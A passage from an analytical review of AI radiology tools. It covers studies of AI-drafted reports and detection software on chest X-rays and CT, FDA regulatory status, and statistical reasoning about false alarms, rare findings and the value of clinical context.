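The discrepancy rates don't show how cases were divided between the two groups, and much depends on that. If cases were randomly assigned to get a draft, the drafts very likely caused the improvement. If the radiologists chose, they may have used drafts more often on simple cases. Suppose simple CT scans have a discrepancy rate of 1% and complicated ones 15%. A group with 24% complicated scans would then have a rate of 4.4%, and a group with 10% would have a rate of 2.4%, even if the drafts had no effect. The radiologists who took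 up First Read may also have been more careful readers than those who didn't. Until Aidoc publishes a full account that rules out such differences, the results are promising but don't prove that drafts prevent errors.

Blinding kept the reviewers from knowingly favouring Aidoc's product, though it would have worked less well if the drafts had a recognisable style. A reviewer can also overlook the same thing as the radiologist, and a well-written report may make this more likely. In the Mayo Clinic study of MAIRA-X, only one of three reviewers noticed most of the errors. If Aidoc had one reviewer per report, the true error rates are probably higher than reported in both groups.

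The reviewers seem to have recorded few minor problems. They disagreed with 5.5% of the CT reports written without drafts and called the discrepancy significant in 4.4% of the reports, or four out of five disagreements. By comparison, the Mayo Clinic reviewers found a critical error in only about one in five of the human reports they wanted changed. Aidoc's figures are therefore a poor guide to whether drafts add small mistakes, such as a wrong measurement.

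The CT result does not necessarily contradict the finding that nearly all CT models did worse than a fixed normal report, because that comparison did not include First Read and counted errors that a radiologist would have had the chance to remove. A draft with several false statements can still help if it also includes a finding the radiologist would have missed. A CT scan has hundreds of slices to search, so there is more to miss than on an X-ray, which could be why the gain was larger for CT.

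### Drafts in daily use at Northwestern

Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals around Chicago, had tried AI drafts in everyday work three years earlier. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the hospitals built from their own records to draft reports on X-rays of every part of the body. The model received the current images, one earlier examination and the reason for the X-ray, so it had some of the context that most detection tools lack. It had about 211 million parameters, far fewer than the models in the Seoul study.

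Between November 2023 and April 2024, radiologists used its drafts for 11,980 examinations, 82% of them of the chest. The researchers compared these with an equal number that the same radiologists had reported just before they started using drafts. Average reporting time fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. The saving of 29.4 seconds had a margin of error of 21.5 seconds, so it could have been as little as eight. Reporting times did not change among colleagues who never used the model, so a general speed-up at the hospitals is unlikely to explain the saving.

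In the median chest report, the radiologists changed, added or deleted words equal to 31% of the draft's length. For other parts of the body, the median was 63%, but the researchers found no evidence that the drafts saved less time.

Radiologists graded 800 of the finished reports without knowing who had written them or whether the writer had started from a draft. Accuracy and writing quality were no different with drafts. Radiologists later issued corrections or additions to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of those written without.

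Huang and colleagues' result is compatible with Aidoc's, because 800 reports are too few to detect a change of the size Aidoc measured. With 400 reports in each group, Aidoc's X-ray rates would have produced about 19 significant discrepancies without drafts and 13 with them, a difference that chance could explain. The Northwestern study is also too small to rule out that drafts caused a few extra errors. It was not randomised, and radiologists could choose when to open a draft.

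The hospitals also tested whether the drafts could be used to warn doctors of an unexpected pneumothorax. A second program searched the text of 97,651 reports for cases that needed attention, but did not alert anyone during the test. It flagged 78 examinations, and the radiologists' reports confirmed a pneumothorax in 56 of them. Radiologists had contacted the treating doctors about an unexpected pneumothorax in 33 cases. The program flagged 24 of these, and the radiologists had described eight of the nine it missed as small, suspected or uncertain.

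The Northwestern program raised 22 false alarms in nearly 100,000 examinations, while the commercial detection tools in the Danish comparison raised up to about 47 in 2,040. These figures aren't directly comparable, because many of the Northwestern X-rays were of other parts of the body and the Danish tools had to find every pneumothorax. But the Northwestern program could also use details in the draft, such as the size of the pneumothorax and whether there was already a drain, to skip cases that the doctors knew about. A flag was ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists took a median of 24.5 minutes to notify the doctors. In one case, an emergency department sent home a patient with a large pneumothorax after a preliminary reading missed it, and had to call the patient back six hours later.

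### Why the time savings vary so much

Other studies of drafts have found larger time savings. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites a reader study, apparently the one with AIRead's drafts, in which the average time per chest X-ray fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Accuracy rose for several findings, with sensitivity for a widened outline of the centre of the chest, for example, increasing from 84.3% to 90.8%. The corresponding author worked for the model's developer.

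In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, a study of real hospital work, the median time to report a chest X-ray fell from two minutes to 32 seconds, and for normal films from two minutes to 12 seconds. The unaided times appear to be rounded to whole minutes, so the exact saving is uncertain, but it was clearly much larger than Northwestern's.

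A draft should save the most typing on normal films, because the radiologist only has to agree with it. Automation bias could also do the most damage on these films. A radiologist who signs a normal draft after 12 seconds has had little time to look for anything the software missed. In the Rhode Island experiment, the word "normal" led radiologists to pass over cancers they had found without help. Reading time alone can't distinguish an efficient radiologist from an inattentive one, so a study also needs to measure accuracy on the same films.

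AI in general also tends to save less time when there is disease to describe. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI reduced average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. All the savings came from films on which the AI found nothing. Films with findings took 18.4 seconds without AI and 18.6 with it. A hospital with many very sick patients might therefore save much less time than an outpatient clinic.

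A trial of Janus-Pro-CXR, the chest X-ray model built on DeepSeek's technology, was better designed for judging quality than Aidoc's or Northwestern's. Radiologists reported on the same patients with and without AI drafts, so differences between patients can't explain the gains. In the trial, described in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, one junior radiologist edited the model's draft for each patient while another wrote a report from scratch, and a senior radiologist then corrected and finalised the reports. The average quality score was 4.36 with drafts and 4.12 without, and the score for agreement on a RADPEER-based scale was 4.30 with drafts and 4.14 without.

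The scores also varied less with drafts. The standard deviation for quality was 0.50 with drafts and 0.80 without, which suggests that the drafts mainly prevented very poor reports. Junior radiologists have more to gain from this than experienced ones. Junior readers may also be more likely to accept the software's mistakes, as the inexperienced readers in the mammogram experiment were.

### Help from marks instead of text

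Most AI assistance in hospitals still consists of marks and scores from detection tools. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a 2026 study of such tools by Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich. Five radiologists with one to six years' experience read the X-rays of 1,200 consecutive patients five times, once without AI and once with each of four commercial products. They looked for effusions, nodules, pneumothorax, areas of possible infection, and masses in the centre of the chest.

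None of the four tools consistently improved accuracy. For effusions and nodules, some radiologists became less accurate with some tools because they reported more findings that weren't there. Three of the five radiologists read faster, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is consistent with automation bias, which the researchers name as a concern.

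The Massachusetts General experiment had the opposite result four years earlier. With Lunit's tool, the six readers' average sensitivity rose from 79.2% to 96.5% for pneumothorax and from 67.3% to 71.9% for pneumonia, with no loss of specificity. They also read each film 3.9 seconds faster. But the experiment used 497 selected films, 80 of which showed a pneumothorax, a much larger share than in the Danish comparison. The Munich study used consecutive patients, so it is the better guide to ordinary work.

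Lemke and colleagues' reference standard may have hidden some of the benefit, though. It relied on the hospital's final reports, plus CT when available, so a real finding that the original radiologist missed could count as a false positive.

False alarms also take time, because a radiologist has to look at each mark before dismissing it. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down for this reason. A draft report at least saves some dictation, but a false sentence may take longer to deal with than a false mark, because the radiologist has to find it, check it against the image and delete it.

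### What regulators have authorised

Software companies in the United States usually bring detection tools to market through 510(k) clearance, which requires them to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Each clearance covers particular findings. Imaging Technology News reports that a DeepHealth chest X-ray tool cleared in September 2026 detects and locates four categories of abnormality: nodules, consolidation, abnormalities in the centre of the chest or at the roots of the lungs, and abnormalities around the lungs such as pneumothorax.

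CT clearances work the same way. a2z Radiology AI sells triage software that flags suspected findings on abdomen and pelvis scans so that someone can look at them sooner. Its first product covered seven findings. Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology AI Expands Abdomen-Pelvis CT Triage Portfolio* (2026) reports that the second added another ten in September, and the same outlet's *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (2026) announced a third clearance in November. None of these clearances makes the software responsible for describing everything on the scan.

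Companies that draft whole reports from the image have so far received only breakthrough device designation:

| Product | Task | US status |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Detects four categories of finding on chest X-rays | Cleared, September 2026 |
| a2z-Abdo-Triage | Flags ten findings on abdominal and pelvic CT | Cleared, September 2026 |
| Cognita CXR | Drafts chest X-ray reports | Breakthrough designation, March 2026 |
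| Aidoc First Read | Drafts chest X-ray reports | Breakthrough designation for four findings, June 2026 |
| Harrison.ai's drafting software | Drafts radiology reports | Breakthrough designation, November 2026 |

The FDA's breakthrough device designation gives a company more regular contact with the agency, some flexibility in trial design, and priority review of its product. It does not allow the company to sell the product. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) reports that nearly 1,300 products have received the designation. Only 16% of designated products have won authorisation, according to Harrison.ai's press release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

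As of June 2026, the FDA had not authorised any of these drafting tools, and it does not appear to have cleared one since. Aidoc and Harrison.ai still described theirs as investigational in late November. American radiologists already use some of them on real patients, but in research studies that an ethics board has approved. Hartford HealthCare, a hospital group in Connecticut, planned to start trying First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units in the summer.

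Aidoc's First Read is meant to draft reports covering more than 100 findings, according to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026), but its breakthrough designation applies to only four life-threatening findings on chest X-rays, according to the company's own announcement (Aidoc, 2026). The designation does not cover CT, where the company's study found the larger gain. Aidoc also names automation bias as a known risk of drafting software in the announcement.

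Lim and colleagues tested a version of AIRead that was for research only in Korea, so their results don't show that a regulator has authorised the product or how well a version on sale would perform.

Regulators and companies have not settled how to test software that can write almost anything. Sham Sokka, DeepHealth's chief operating and technology officer, told Palmer that developers have mostly validated tools on their sensitivity for single findings, but that with drafts "you have to be highly specific, as well". If a model can report 100 findings, with a specificity of 99% for each and independent errors, it will write at least one false finding on 63% of normal films. Bringing that below 10% requires a specificity of about 99.9% for every finding.

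Measuring such a rate requires thousands of films without the finding, and measuring sensitivity for a rare finding requires a large collection of films that show it. Louis Blankemeier, Cognita's chief executive, told Palmer that testing every finding separately would be infeasible. A test would also have to cover descriptions of location, severity and change. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, says they are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely.

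In the figures they have released so far, companies emphasise speed and extra detections. Cognita reports an 18% gain in efficiency from preliminary internal data, and improvements in detection of 16% to 65% depending on the finding (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). Harrison.ai reports that its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot reader study. In a separate internal test on 14 important findings, its drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. Some of those detections would be lost in practice because radiologists sometimes reject correct suggestions. The value of the rest depends on how many false findings the drafts contained and how many of those a radiologist would have left in the signed report.

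## What the cases share, where they differ, and what carries over to CT

The seven main comparisons differ in the task, the patients, the opponent and the information on each side:

| Case and task | Patients | Compared with | Reference standard | Information | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annalise: score 124 findings | 2,568 X-ray cases, enriched with disease | 20 radiologists in a reader study | Panel of chest radiologists | The same test cases for both | Software |
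| Four tools in Denmark: detect three findings | 2,040 consecutive hospital patients | Original reports | Panel that could open other images | Software: one film. Radiologists: also history and earlier films | Similar misses, fewer false alarms from radiologists |
| ChestLink: clear normal films | 1,529 consecutive hospital patients | Original reports | Panel of chest radiologists | Software: the film. Radiologists: also history and earlier films | Software missed less but cleared only 8.5% of films |
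| Five models in Seoul: write a report | 478 emergency patients who also had a CT | Original reports, mostly by trainees | Blind grading, then CT | Models: one film. Radiologists: their usual information | One model beat the radiologists, four did worse |
| Template test: write an X-ray or CT report | 2,999 X-ray and 7,435 CT examinations | A fixed normal report | The radiologist's report | Models: images, sometimes with the reason for the examination. Template: nothing | A few X-ray models beat the template, almost no CT models did |
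| RadLE: name one diagnosis | 50 hard cases, later 200 | Radiologists | One agreed diagnosis per case | The same images for both | Radiologists, narrowly in the later version |
| First Read: draft a report for a radiologist | Over 20,000 X-ray and CT cases | Radiologists without drafts | Blind specialist reviewers | One group also had the draft | Radiologists with drafts |

Some of the differences in the last column come from the task the software was given. Oxipit's software missed many effusions when it was used to detect findings, but it missed almost no films with critical findings when it only had to identify normal ones.

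Other differences come from study design. Annalise beat radiologists on nearly every finding in its reader study, yet in Denmark a version of the same tool raised more false alarms than the radiologists did. Both studies tested detection, but in the Danish one the patients were consecutive, the radiologists had the history and earlier films, and the researchers scored yes-or-no answers at a fixed threshold instead of calculating an AUC.

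Results also depend on what a model is compared with. In Seoul, AIRead only had to beat very short reports. In the template test, the radiologist's report was the answer key, so no model could have beaten a radiologist. MAIRA-2's loss to radiologists in Seoul is therefore consistent with its win over the template on X-rays.

Across several designs, software that reports more of the real findings also reports more false ones. The harm from these false findings grows with the length of the list.

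### How false alarms add up

If a tool checks a healthy patient for 100 findings, each with specificity *s*, it will report an average of 100 × (1 − *s*) false findings. If the errors are independent, the chance of no false findings is *s*¹⁰⁰, so the chance of at least one is 1 − *s*¹⁰⁰.

| Specificity for each finding | False findings per healthy patient | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 99% |
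| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |

A specificity of 99% would look excellent in a study of one finding. Over 100 findings at that specificity, about 37% of healthy patients would get a clean report, 37% would get one false finding, and 26% would get two or more. A department that reads 100 films a day would have roughly 100 false statements a day to catch.

Real errors are often correlated. This leaves the average number of false findings unchanged but concentrates them in fewer patients. Suppose the 100 findings fall into 20 groups of five related ones, such as consolidation, collapse and mass, and a misleading shadow always causes false findings for all five in a group. At 99% specificity, only 18% of healthy patients get a false finding, but each of them gets at least five. In the extreme case, where all 100 errors occur together, 1% of patients get 100 false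 findings and everyone else gets none.

Errors can also cluster because some films are harder than others. Suppose one film in five is a poor bedside film with a false-alarm rate of 3% per finding, while the rate on the others is 0.5%. The average is still 1%. About half of all patients get at least one false finding, but 95% of those with poor films do, and the poor films average three false findings per film. The Danish tools were closer to this pattern, with false alarms for airspace disease concentrated on the films that had the most other findings. In the Rome study, by contrast, the share of films without a false alarm was almost exactly what independent errors would produce.

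Clustered errors have mixed effects on a radiologist who checks the output. The radiologist can dismiss five false statements about one shadow almost as quickly as a single false statement. But if the errors are concentrated in the films that are hardest to read, the radiologist gets the least reliable drafts for those patients.

### Why rare findings stay uncertain

Every model in Seoul missed all ten cases of miliary nodules, but with so few cases, a model's true sensitivity could still be as high as about 31%. If a model's true sensitivity is *s*, its chance of missing all ten is (1 − *s*)¹⁰. That chance falls to 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% interval, when *s* is 30.8%.

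High scores on a few cases are just as uncertain. The first four rows below come from Lim and colleagues, and the last is an invented result for comparison:

| Finding | Found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miliary nodules, all five models | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–31% |
| Mass at the root of the lung, AIRead | 8 of 10 | 80% | 44–98% |
| Pneumothorax, AIRead | 7 of 9 | 78% | 40–97% |
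| Air in the centre of the chest, AIRead | 1 of 1 | 100% | 3–100% |
| Any finding, larger study | 80 of 100 | 80% | 71–87% |

A hundred cases give a usable estimate, but collecting that many takes a very large number of films when a finding is rare. If one patient in 1,000 has the finding, researchers need 100,000 consecutive films to expect 100 cases, and about 117,000 to be 95% sure of getting that many. At that rate, a study the size of the Danish one would include about two cases, and even the 40,006 examinations that Sharma and colleagues set aside to test MAIRA-X would include only about 40.

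Labelling films takes more work than collecting them. At the pace of the radiologists who labelled the IBM test set, 100,000 films would take 20,000 hours to label. Researchers can avoid most of this work by searching old reports for the finding, but they then get only cases where a radiologist noticed it, which are likely to be easier. A test on such cases can't show whether software finds what radiologists overlook.

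Proving a very high specificity also takes many films, though films without a rare finding are easy to get. Showing that specificity is at least 99.9%, with the same 95% interval, would take about 3,700 such films with no false alarms.

### Radiologists and two tools on 102 chest CT scans

CT shows many findings more clearly than X-rays do, but it also produces far more image to search. Both differences affect radiologists as well as software, so clearer images alone are not a reason to expect software to compare better with radiologists on CT than on X-rays.

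Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, compared AI and radiologists directly on lung nodules. They used 102 routine scans from a Japanese university hospital, which contained 353 nodules or larger masses. The patients had confirmed or suspected lung cancer, including cancer that had spread to the lungs. Two radiologists, with 19 and 5 years' experience in chest imaging, marked every nodule they could see, and commercial products from Fujifilm and Plusman also marked nodules. Two other radiologists set the reference standard, and one of them also looked at what the readers and the tools had marked.

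| Reader | Sensitivity | False alarms per scan | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A (19 years) | 90.4% | 1.61 | 66.0% |
| Radiologist B (5 years) | 94.3% | 3.56 | 47.8% |
| Fujifilm | 89.2% | 5.28 | 36.9% |
| Plusman | 80.2% | 7.97 | 25.8% |

Radiologist A found only about four more nodules than the Fujifilm tool, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference in false alarms was much larger, with about 164 over all the scans for Radiologist A and 539 for the tool. A different threshold would not have removed this gap, because raising it would have made the tool miss more nodules, and it already found slightly fewer than either radiologist.

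These figures also show that looking for one finding on CT requires many judgments. A chest X-ray tool gives a single answer for "nodule", while a CT tool has to judge every small round shape in the lungs. The false marks included places where blood vessels branch and a joint between a rib and the breastbone. If a scan has 1,000 small round shapes, a tool that judges 99.5% of the harmless ones correctly will still leave about five false marks. The calculation for 100 findings on an X-ray therefore understates the problem on CT.

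The paper's abstract states that numerous nodules made the AI perform worse, but the data support this only for Plusman. In scans with ten or more nodules, its odds of detecting each one were 0.54 times as high (95% interval 0.31 to 0.95) after adjustment for other features, which would lower a sensitivity of 80% to about 68%. Before adjustment, the effect was not statistically significant. All 138 nodules in this group came from six patients, and the published method doesn't mention correcting for similarity between nodules in the same patient. Radiologist A showed no such drop, but six patients are too few to establish whether scans with many nodules are harder for software than for people.

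Plusman also did worse on masses of 3 cm or more, although there were only 20. In one example, both tools missed a large mass that both radiologists found. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that developers train such software mainly on screening scans, where nodules are typically small and solitary. Radiologist A instead did worse on faint, hazy nodules and on nodules beside vessels. Both radiologists missed one hazy nodule that both tools marked.

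The study's design probably worked against the software. The scans had slices 5 mm thick, while developers typically train these tools on slices of about 1 mm. A 6 mm nodule may appear on only one or two of the thick slices, with a blurred edge. In an earlier study that Watanabe and colleagues cite, the Fujifilm tool did well on thin-slice screening scans, with few false alarms. Plusman also marks nodules as small as 2 mm, but the reference standard included solid nodules only if they were at least 3 mm, so some of its false alarms were real nodules. With only two radiologists, the study is weak evidence about radiologists in general. Reviews that pooled many studies have found that software has higher average sensitivity than radiologists.

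### One finding, a whole report, or help for a radiologist

"AI can read CT" could mean that software detects one abnormality, writes a whole report by itself, or makes a radiologist more accurate. Results on X-rays carry over to CT differently for each of these meanings.

Software can detect a single finding well on CT, as it can on X-rays. The largest recent example is in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026). Aidoc's software for detecting blood clots in the lungs agreed with radiologists on 97.8% of 32,501 scans at Northwell Health, an American hospital group, including 98.2% of negative scans and 93.8% of positive ones. These figures imply that roughly 9% of the scans were positive, so a program that called every scan negative would have agreed with the radiologists about nine times in ten. The software did much better than that,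 but agreement doesn't show whether the software or the radiologists were right in the roughly 700 cases where they differed.

AI has worked less smoothly for nodules in practice. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) found that a tool in clinical use at Massachusetts General Hospital often disagreed with the radiologists' reports. Direct comparisons with radiologists are also scarce. All seven studies of CT nodule detection in *A Systematic Review of AI Performance in Lung Cancer Detection* gave the software's sensitivity, but only some gave its specificity or the radiologists' results. A hospital can't infer from success with one finding, product or slice thickness that another will work as well.

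Success at detecting findings on X-rays is very weak evidence that AI can write a whole CT report, and in the template test, which is direct evidence, the CT models did poorly. According to Corbière and colleagues, these models added between 0.4 and 3.2 unsupported significant findings per report. They also described real findings less accurately than the X-ray models did. The five best models on abdominal CT got the diagnosis right for 64–82% of the significant findings they described, compared with 74–91% for the five best on chest X-rays. Commercial systems, which were not in the test, may do better.

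Assisted reading has more promising results on CT, chiefly from the preliminary First Read study. Radiologists could use help with CT. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of nodule detection, points out that they don't know how many nodules there are to find and are often short of time. For abdominal and pelvic CT, Fahrner and Rajpurkar (2025) built a system that detects 63 findings and drafts the text, and had seven radiologists read 50 scans each. That is too few to assess each finding separately, since a finding present in 2% of patients would appear about once per reader.

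In the Japanese nodule study, Radiologist A missed about 34 nodules. Even if the Fujifilm tool had marked all of them, the radiologist would have had to dismiss about 16 false marks for each extra nodule found. For Radiologist B, who missed about 20, the figure would be 27. That could be worthwhile if the extra nodules are early cancers and each false mark takes a second to dismiss, but not if the false marks lead to further scans.

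### Would history and earlier images close the gap?

Many developers would object that these comparisons reflect the data and context the software was not given. Mall and colleagues at Harrison.ai write that their company's own detection tools help with only one of the mental steps behind a report. A radiologist also compares earlier examinations and weighs the patient's history. Mall and colleagues also argue that general models fail on complex cases because they lack detailed knowledge of radiology, which has to come from large, carefully prepared collections of images and reports. On this view, the gap will close as models receive better training data and more context.

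MAIRA-X is the best evidence for this view. It was trained on 2.4 million Mayo Clinic examinations and given earlier films for comparison, and its reports came close to the radiologists' in blind review. Sharma and colleagues found that 97.4% of its sentences needed no correction, compared with 97.7% of the radiologists'. Most of the remaining gap was in omissions. At least one reportable finding or device was missing from 12.7% of the AI reports, compared with 8.0% of the radiologists'.

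Access to earlier films can't explain most of the progress, though, because the previous model, MAIRA-2, could use them too. MAIRA-X scored 86.0 out of 100 on whether a line or tube was new, moved, removed or unchanged, compared with 76.7 for MAIRA-2. The likelier cause is training on the same hospitals' films and reports, with special attention to devices. Another hospital might not see the same gain without training on its own records.

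More data will help least with rare findings. A finding present in one patient in 1,000 would appear about 2,400 times in the Mayo collection, but only about 26 times in CT-RATE, the public collection of chest CT scans. A finding present in one patient in 100,000 would appear only about 24 times even in the Mayo collection.

Missing context could explain the Danish false alarms on old scars and the Turkish result, in which an emergency physician without the patients' histories raised more false alarms than the software. It doesn't explain the Japanese CT result, because the radiologists there had no clinical information either and still raised fewer false alarms than the tools. Unsuitable training data could explain that result, since the tools had probably learned from thinner slices.

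Researchers have also begun to measure what context adds by supplying it piece by piece. Xiang and colleagues did this with CPVB-RG on MIMIC-CXR, scoring the reports on 14 findings by F1:

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Current film only | 0.311 |
| Plus an earlier film, without the order of the two | 0.298 |
| Plus the order | 0.347 |
| Plus clinical text, such as the reason for the X-ray | 0.471 |
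| Plus a component that compares the films and links them to the text | 0.515 |

The earlier film didn't help until the model also received the order, and even then it added much less than the text. Some of the text's value probably has little to do with the image, since a request that mentions a known effusion makes "effusion" a good guess before anyone looks at the film. Radiologists rightly use such hints too, but a higher score from this source doesn't mean that the model detects more in the image.

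Using more than one earlier film has helped very little so far. *TALON* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that weighs up to five earlier films separately, according to whether each is more useful for showing stability or change. On 1,920 test cases with at least five earlier films, the model's F1 was 0.548 with one, 0.549 with three and 0.553 with all five. The extra films can still matter for a particular patient. In one case, a rival model misread a shadow at the base of the right lung as a new pneumonia, while TALON, using films going back almost four years, correctly reported long-standing scarring and partial collapse.

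General-purpose models have trouble with a series of films even when they don't have to write a report. *MI-CXR* (Cho, Han and Do, 2026) gave 14 models five successive films of one patient and asked, for example, when an abnormality first appeared or whether it came back. The models averaged 29.3% on 5,311 five-choice questions, where guessing would score 20%. The best, the open model InternVL3.5-38B, scored 41.8%, and GPT-5.2 scored 41.1%. Medical models did no better than general ones. Many models could describe the change between two films when told which two to compare, but they often failed to combine several changes into a consistent history. All of these models are at least a generation old, and newer ones may do much better.

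The evidence on CT is even thinner. *ALTER* (2026) describes a model that compares regions of a chest CT with the same regions on an earlier scan. On one measure of word overlap, the model improved on the baseline more in patients without an earlier CT (from 7.1 to 12.7) than in patients with one (from 9.5 to 10.5). If the comparison were the main benefit, the gain should be largest in patients with an earlier scan, so this result suggests that most of the improvement came from other changes to the design. Because it measures only word overlap, it doesn't show that earlier scans are useless to a model.
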